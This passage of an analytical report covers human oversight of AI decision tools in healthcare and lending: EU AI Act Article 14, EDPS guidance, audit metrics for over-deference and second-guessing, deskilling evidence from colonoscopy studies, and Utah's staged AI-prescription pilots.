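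AHRQ also notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, but that checking its output carefully uses up some of the time saved. Clinicians may check less to get the full saving. A hospital that expects a tool to save four minutes per patient should find out how much of that time remains when doctors review the output properly.

The brief also raises a longer-term problem. A radiologist who always reads images with AI may gradually lose the ability to read them without it, and so become worse at catching its mistakes. Clinicians may also remember less about a patient when software writes the notes, because people tend to remember what they produce better than what they read. If so, even a tool that never recommends a diagnosis could leave a doctor with less context for the next decision.

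The brief imposes no duties on hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It mainly recommends organizational measures: formal governance of AI tools, checks for risk and bias, staff training, continued monitoring after launch and confidential reporting of safety incidents. These measures could reveal that doctors are following bad advice, but the hospital still has to decide which cases doctors review and what they see.

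### The EU rule that names automation bias

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

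The high-risk category includes AI in many medical devices and software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. But Article 14 does not apply to either yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the article until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group and cautions companies against treating the delay as a general pause in AI regulation.

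Some systems may stay exempt for longer. If a private bank starts using a credit model before December 2027, Article 14 will apply to the model only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A bank that keeps using an old model could therefore have weaker legal duties than a competitor that has bought a newer, better one.

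Article 14's requirement that people be aware of automation bias is modest, and Qazi and colleagues' trial of physicians with AI training suggests that awareness is not enough. The article also requires that people be able to override the system, but it does not mention the harm they can do by overriding it too often.

It is also unclear how a regulator would decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the screen has an override button and that staff have attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether staff override the model when it is wrong and accept its output when it is right. A bank or hospital that has already compared the model alone with staff using it will have much of the evidence a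 stricter regulator might want.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) examines common assumptions about human oversight and gives real cases in which those assumptions failed. These cases are useful to anyone designing a review, although the paper is not binding and does not interpret the law.

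The EDPS's best-known example is VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of further domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS therefore questions how independent the officers' judgment was, but accepts that the rate may also reflect trust in the tool. An agreement rate alone is not enough to determine whether officers judged independently.

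A Polish example gives better evidence of a failed handoff because it includes the working conditions. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to change the result, but many had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so advisers could get into trouble for making them.

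The paper also describes a study by the European Commission's research centre involving 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A lender therefore cannot rely on its loan officers to correct a discriminatory model, and has to test the model for discrimination before they use it.

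The EDPS suggests that an organization whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, but as practical advice. A bank, for example, would ask whether it was willing to let its model decide loan applications without anyone checking. If not, adding a nominal reviewer would not solve the problem.

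The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the earlier paper into questions for EU institutions to ask themselves. The questions include whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift and whether they can stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. Others cover whether the institution records every override, offers an appeal, and periodically tests how staff decide without the system. The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal test of compliance, and a lender or hospital can borrow from it freely.

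Two of its recommendations need care. The checklist includes showing confidence scores, but in Behzad and colleagues' experiment, the scores made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes when the scores were high. It also warns that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. That warning is sensible for a system meant to run alone, but it should not discourage a bank from referring 40% of applications to officers if its tests show that officers judge those applications better.

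### Whether people can do what the rules require

Ben Green, who also ran some of the lending experiments described earlier, made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Green argues that the evidence does not support human oversight as a safeguard and that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions offer only superficial protection. The post adds that such rules may create jobs that exist mainly to take the blame when a system fails.

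Green's objection is strongest against rules that require a person to check every output of a model that is usually right, since people in that position often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Such rules may also do harm indirectly, because a hospital that believes its doctors will catch the software's mistakes has less reason to test the software before buying it.

People can still contribute information that a model lacks, as the suppliers and the Chinese loan officers described earlier did. The objection is therefore a reason to give people jobs they can do, and two main proposals would change the law's approach accordingly.

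One approach is to treat human review as a right of appeal, as the Consumer Credit Directive does. Suppose a model declines 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly because it lacked some important fact. An officer who checks every refusal has to find the one mistake in every 20 files, usually without the missing fact. If 40 of those 50 people appeal, along with 60 of the others, the officer sees only 100 files, 40 of which contain a mistake, and the applicants explain what they think went wrong.

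Appeals have limits too. In this example, ten people who were wrongly refused never appeal, perhaps because they don't understand the notice or have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The officer hearing an appeal may also defer to the model. A bank can reduce that risk by having the officer consider the new information before seeing the original score. In medicine, a patient whom software has wrongly cleared usually has no reason to appeal.

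The other proposal places the duty on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before that use begins, and the public could scrutinize both. The EDPS describes a related scheme by the legal scholar Johann Laux, which assumes that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Organizations would rotate overseers, involve more than one person in reviews, test their oversight and publish the results, and answer to the courts. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that overseers should be part of an organization's wider system of governance.

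This approach addresses the problem more directly, because the institution, not the loan officer, controls the workload, the screen and the choice of model. It also costs more. A hospital with dozens of AI tools could not run a large trial of each, and a requirement to publish test results might encourage it to choose easy tests. Requiring the strongest evidence only for tools that can do serious harm would make the cost more manageable.

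The two proposals are compatible, and neither requires a person to approve every decision. An appeal helps someone whose case went wrong, and institutional testing can reveal a pattern of mistakes that nobody appealed.

### What the designer still has to decide

The rules and guidance on human review largely agree that a useful review requires a reviewer with the authority to reject the model's output and the competence and information to judge it. The FDA and the EDPS also stress that the reviewer needs enough time, although neither says how many minutes a case needs or how many cases a person can review in a day.

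The laws and guidance give much less help with designing the handoff. None specifies how accurate the person and model must be together, or requires them to beat the model alone. The EDPS mentions that people can give their own judgment before seeing the system's, but the laws don't specify the order. Both the laws and the guidance cover over-deference far more than excessive second-guessing, so a bank could follow all the advice on automation bias while its officers routinely override the model and reject good applicants.

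Designers should therefore use tests to decide how to divide the work, and then check whether the law allows that division. The test results and the law will sometimes conflict. For example, an EU lender has to offer consumers a human review even if tests show that officers make routine decisions worse. It can often do so by letting the model decide under one of Article 22's exceptions and training a smaller group of officers to hear appeals, instead of having someone review every score.

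## Auditing a handoff in use and changing it

A test before launch covers one version of a model, used by one group of staff on one mix of cases. Once the handoff is in use, staff get used to the model, the vendor replaces it, and different patients or borrowers arrive. An institution therefore has to keep measuring how people use the model's advice, and to decide in advance what would lead it to give the model more or less authority.

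### Three rates and two teams

Three rates give a manager most of what the agreement rate leaves out:

over-deference rate = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

second-guessing rate = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

share of overrides that were right = wrong recommendations rejected / all recommendations rejected

Suppose two teams each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with the same model, which is right in 900 cases.

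| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 855 | 885 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Over-deference rate | 60% | 30% |
| Second-guessing rate | 5% | 1.7% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 47% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 895 | 955 |

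On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so Team A is right in 855 + 40 = 895 cases, five fewer than the model alone. Team B is right in 955. A manager who saw only the agreement rate, which is the same for both teams, would miss this difference.

Second-guessing causes 45 of Team A's 105 errors, even though the team's second-guessing rate is only 5% and its over-deference rate is 60%. This is because the model gives nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones.

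The manager should first check that the teams get similar cases, ideally by assigning cases at random. Team A did slightly worse than the model, which could easily be luck, but the gap between the teams is far too large to be luck.

Telling Team A to trust the model more would achieve little, because even if the team never overrode the model, it would avoid 45 errors but make 40 new ones. The manager should read the 45 wrong overrides and look for a pattern. If the team gave the same reason for 30 of them and never gave it for a correct override, no longer accepting that reason would raise the team to 925 correct decisions. Team B's results show that people can catch at least 70 of the model's 100 mistakes. Team B may have more time for each case, or may record its own answer before seeing the model's. The manager can test either explanation by giving Team A the same arrangement for a random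 half of its cases.

Team B mainly needs to review the 30 cases in which it followed the model's mistakes. The over-deference rate counts all 30, including any mistakes that nobody could have caught. If none of those files contained any sign of the right answer, the remedy is a better model or better information.

Counting correct decisions also treats all errors as equally bad. When their costs differ, overrides are worth having if:

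share that are right > cost of a wrong override / (cost of a wrong override + saving from a right one)

The invented hospital treats a miss as nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. A radiologist who dismisses a flag saves a scan but risks a miss, so those overrides must be right more than 90% of the time to do more good than harm. A radiologist who orders a scan without a flag risks only an unnecessary scan, so those overrides break even at 10%. If the hospital pooled both kinds of override and found that 80% were right, it could not tell whether overrides were helping patients.

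### What people thought before they saw the advice

None of these rates shows whether the model changed anyone's mind. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that do, both of which require staff to record an answer before seeing the model's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often staff switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often staff kept the right answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong.

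Suppose Team A had recorded its staff's first answers, and staff had started with the same wrong answer in 20 of the 60 model mistakes they followed. In the other 40, they gave up a right answer. They kept a right answer in the 40 cases where they correctly overrode the model, so their relative self-reliance is 40 out of 80, or 50%. A different screen might save some of the right answers that staff gave up, but it would not help with the 20 cases they misjudged from the start. Those need training or better information.

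Published figures are a poor guide to what a hospital should expect from its own staff. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers. Few of the experiments tracked how reliance develops over time.

### Getting the data when outcomes are late or missing

An institution can't calculate any of these rates without knowing when the model was wrong. A hospital may not find out until months later, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Four sources of data can supply some of this missing information.

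The quickest way to measure over-deference is for the institution to plant old cases with known answers in the ordinary queue, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation. If staff accept 50% of the wrong recommendations in 100 planted cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. With 25 cases, it is about 20 points. The wrong recommendations should resemble mistakes the model actually makes, because staff may catch an absurd error but miss a plausible one.

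Staff should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are. The institution must keep the results out of real records and never alter the advice on a live patient or applicant. It should also keep planted cases rare, since people learn to distrust a screen that is often wrong. Planting one case in 200 would give a department that reads 20,000 images a year its 100 cases. In lending, planted cases test only how officers read a file.

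In a blind second read, another professional judges a real case without seeing the model's output or the first decision. Reviewing only overrides would miss every model mistake that staff followed. For Team A, the hospital could review all 85 overrides and a random fifth of the 915 agreements. Those 183 agreements should include about 12 such mistakes. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of about 60 among all the agreements, although chance could put the estimate anywhere from roughly 30 to 90.

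Second readers make mistakes too. One who is right 90% of the time would dispute about 11 of those 12 mistakes, but also about 17 of the 171 correct decisions. Someone has to settle the 28 disagreements, with a third reading or a later test result, before the hospital counts any of them as errors.

The third source is a small random sample of cases that staff decide without the model. It shows how well they now decide on their own, and the hospital can use it to redraw the boundary between automated and human decisions when the model improves. Switching the model off for whole days is easier than for single patients, but the hospital has to choose the days at random, or they may be the days when senior staff are working. Patients in the sample also go without the model's help, so it should be no larger than the hospital needs.

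Finally, a bank can follow the loans that officers approved against the model's advice. A six-month-old loan has had little time to default, so the bank should compare these loans with others of the same age and use missed payments as an early sign of default. Suppose the overridden applicants had an average predicted default risk of 26%, and approved applicants just inside the cutoff had 18%. If the officers knew nothing useful beyond the model's prediction, the first group should miss payments about 1.4 times as often. The officers have probably picked the better risks among the applicants the model advised against if both groups miss payments equally often.

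### What reliance rates can miss

Clinicians don't always use decision support to make the decision the model was built for. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who measure only trust, reliance, acceptance and accuracy on the model's own task can miss both a system's benefits and its failures. A doctor may follow only part of a recommendation. A wrong diagnosis may still prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, and an explanation may be useful mainly for justifying a decision to a colleague. An alert that appears after the doctor has entered the order could match the order every time and still have no value.

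This objection matters most for software that summarizes records, forecasts several outcomes or suggests a list of diagnoses, and much less for a recommendation to approve or decline a loan, which the officer has to follow or reject. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to study clinicians' wider goals in realistic conditions, but they don't propose abandoning reliance measures. Their position paper is based largely on earlier studies and does not test whether other measures predict benefit to patients any better.

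An audit can answer much of the objection by tracking what happens next as well as what staff clicked. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, but the alert prompts her to check the patient's blood pressure an hour sooner. The log records an override, even though the alert did some good. If the hospital hid a random share of alerts during a trial, it could measure this benefit by comparing how soon nurses checked patients whose alerts were shown and patients whose alerts were hidden.

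### Whether people lose their skills

A 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that regular use of AI can weaken doctors' skills. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that helps doctors detect growths in the colon. Doctors then used it on some dates and not on others.

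Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

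This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from anything else that changed that winter, because it included no doctors who never received the software. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, and that it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to go without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation and calls the finding an early signal.

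One known difference between the two groups of patients strengthens the result. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after, and since men are more likely to have adenomas, this change alone should have raised the detection rate.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and that it was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That difference between centres could be chance, since a centre with an unusually good first three months would tend to fall back anyway. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before (0.062 and 0.063), but these were too rare to rule out a decline.

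A later, longer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tracked 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After |
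|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore fade once the software is gone. That would not help a hospital that keeps its software, because its doctors are in the same position as the Polish ones.

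The Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The software had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without software did not decline, although practice alone may have improved their skills over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with such software did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials and finds that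 the software helps trainees while they use it. It identifies their later performance without the software as the priority for research.

Whether a lost skill matters depends on the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues note that losing speed at mental arithmetic is less concerning, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Software that looks for polyps is less reliable than a calculator, and only the doctor can find what it misses. A hospital should therefore track how well staff perform without the software, especially on the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

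Loss of skill can also distort an audit. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the software arrived, and now find them in 27% with it and 22% without it. A hospital that compared only the current figures would credit the software with a gain of five percentage points, even though its doctors find slightly fewer adenomas with the software than they did before it arrived. Zhou writes that Budzyń and colleagues ask whether this effect has inflated the benefits in published trials, which is hard to judge without examining each trial's design. A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring its staff's performance before launch.

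### When an update makes old habits wrong

Staff also learn where a model tends to fail, and a new version can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose an X-ray model often mistakes old scars for disease, so radiologists have learned to ignore it for patients with scars and follow it for everyone else. The vendor then releases a version that handles scars well but makes more mistakes on other patients. The table covers 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have scars.

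| Correct decisions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model, patients with scars | 40 | 95 |
| Model, other patients | 860 | 835 |
| Model alone, all patients | 900 | 930 |
| Radiologists' own reading, patients with scars | 85 | 85 |
| Radiologists with the model, all patients | 945 | 920 |

The new model is more accurate, but the department gets 25 more cases wrong and now does worse than the model alone. The radiologists have kept habits that used to work, so they now reject good advice about scars and follow more bad advice elsewhere.

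Announcing that accuracy had risen from 90% to 93% would not have prevented this. Before switching, the hospital should run both versions on the same old cases and tell staff which kinds of patients now get different advice. Within a few weeks, it should plant new test cases and restart its three rates from zero, since an average across both versions would describe neither. The contract should require the vendor to give advance notice of updates. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance changes as a system's performance changes, so the usual size of this effect in clinics is unknown.

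### Handing over authority in stages

An institution can also begin with full human review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with acne prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. An AI can then issue a first prescription (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026).

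| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has prescribed, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm that the AI's output causes.

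These targets provide less assurance than they seem to. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That risk may be acceptable for mild acne treatments but not for riskier drugs.

The agreement target is also weak because physicians who see the AI's prescription before approving it may simply go along with it, which would help the AI pass. The company could make the test stricter by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. The seriousness of each disagreement also matters, since five disagreements about the strength of a cream are less worrying than one about a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

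Utah's other pilots handle agreement between the AI and physicians differently. For a prescription renewal pilot with a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Another pilot, with Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the company grades disagreements by medical risk, which is more informative than a simple count. After about three months, physicians were still authorizing every request, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits. The results that Doctronic published in May come from reviews by its own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription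 refill pilot program in Utah*. Outside physicians would have less reason to want the AI to pass.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. It warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement rates could miss this harm, because a physician and the AI can both find that a renewal meets the rules without checking whether the patient still needs the drug.

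The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to the staged approach itself in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning of a path on which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That fairly describes the third stage of the acne pilot. But continuous review protects patients only if reviewers catch mistakes, and a careful blind check of 10% of cases may catch more than hurried approval of all of them. The objection is stronger for rare, serious harm. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is dangerous, a 10% sample has only a one in ten chance of including it. Reviewing every reported side effect helps only when the patient notices and reports one.

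An institution also needs rules for taking authority back from a model. The invented bank might let its model approve applicants with a default risk below 6%, while officers review a random 5% of them without seeing the model's output. If missed payments ran at twice the expected rate for two months, or if the vendor replaced the model, officers would go back to reviewing every application until the bank had repeated its tests. The bank should write these conditions down before launch, when nobody yet depends on the savings from automation.

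### Warning signs

Each sign in the table has more than one possible cause, so the first remedy is often a test.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises but the model is no more accurate | Staff have stopped checking, or have learned when the model is reliable | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many staff catch |
| Staff make few overrides, nearly all of them right, but follow many mistakes | Staff override only when the mistake is obvious | Have staff record their own answer first |
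| The share of overrides that are right falls below break-even | Weak reasons, overconfidence or personal ties | Sort overrides by direction and reason, and withdraw the reasons that do harm |
| Staff close most alerts within seconds | Too many false alarms, or alerts that repeat what staff already know | Check a sample of dismissed alerts, then change the cutoff or remove the useless ones |
| Two teams get different results on similar cases | Different workloads, screens or ideas of their role | Give one team the other's arrangement for a random half of its cases |
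| Results without the model get worse | Loss of skill, or harder cases | Retest staff on a fixed set of old cases, then schedule regular practice without the model |
| Errors or overrides jump after an update | Old habits no longer fit, or the new version is worse for some groups | Run both versions on the same cases and tell staff what has changed |
| Overridden loans go bad as often as the model predicted | Officers have no useful soft information, or their pay rewards volume | Check the recorded reasons and the bonus scheme |
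| Scores no longer match outcomes | The mix of patients or borrowers has changed | Suspend automatic decisions for the affected group and recalibrate |
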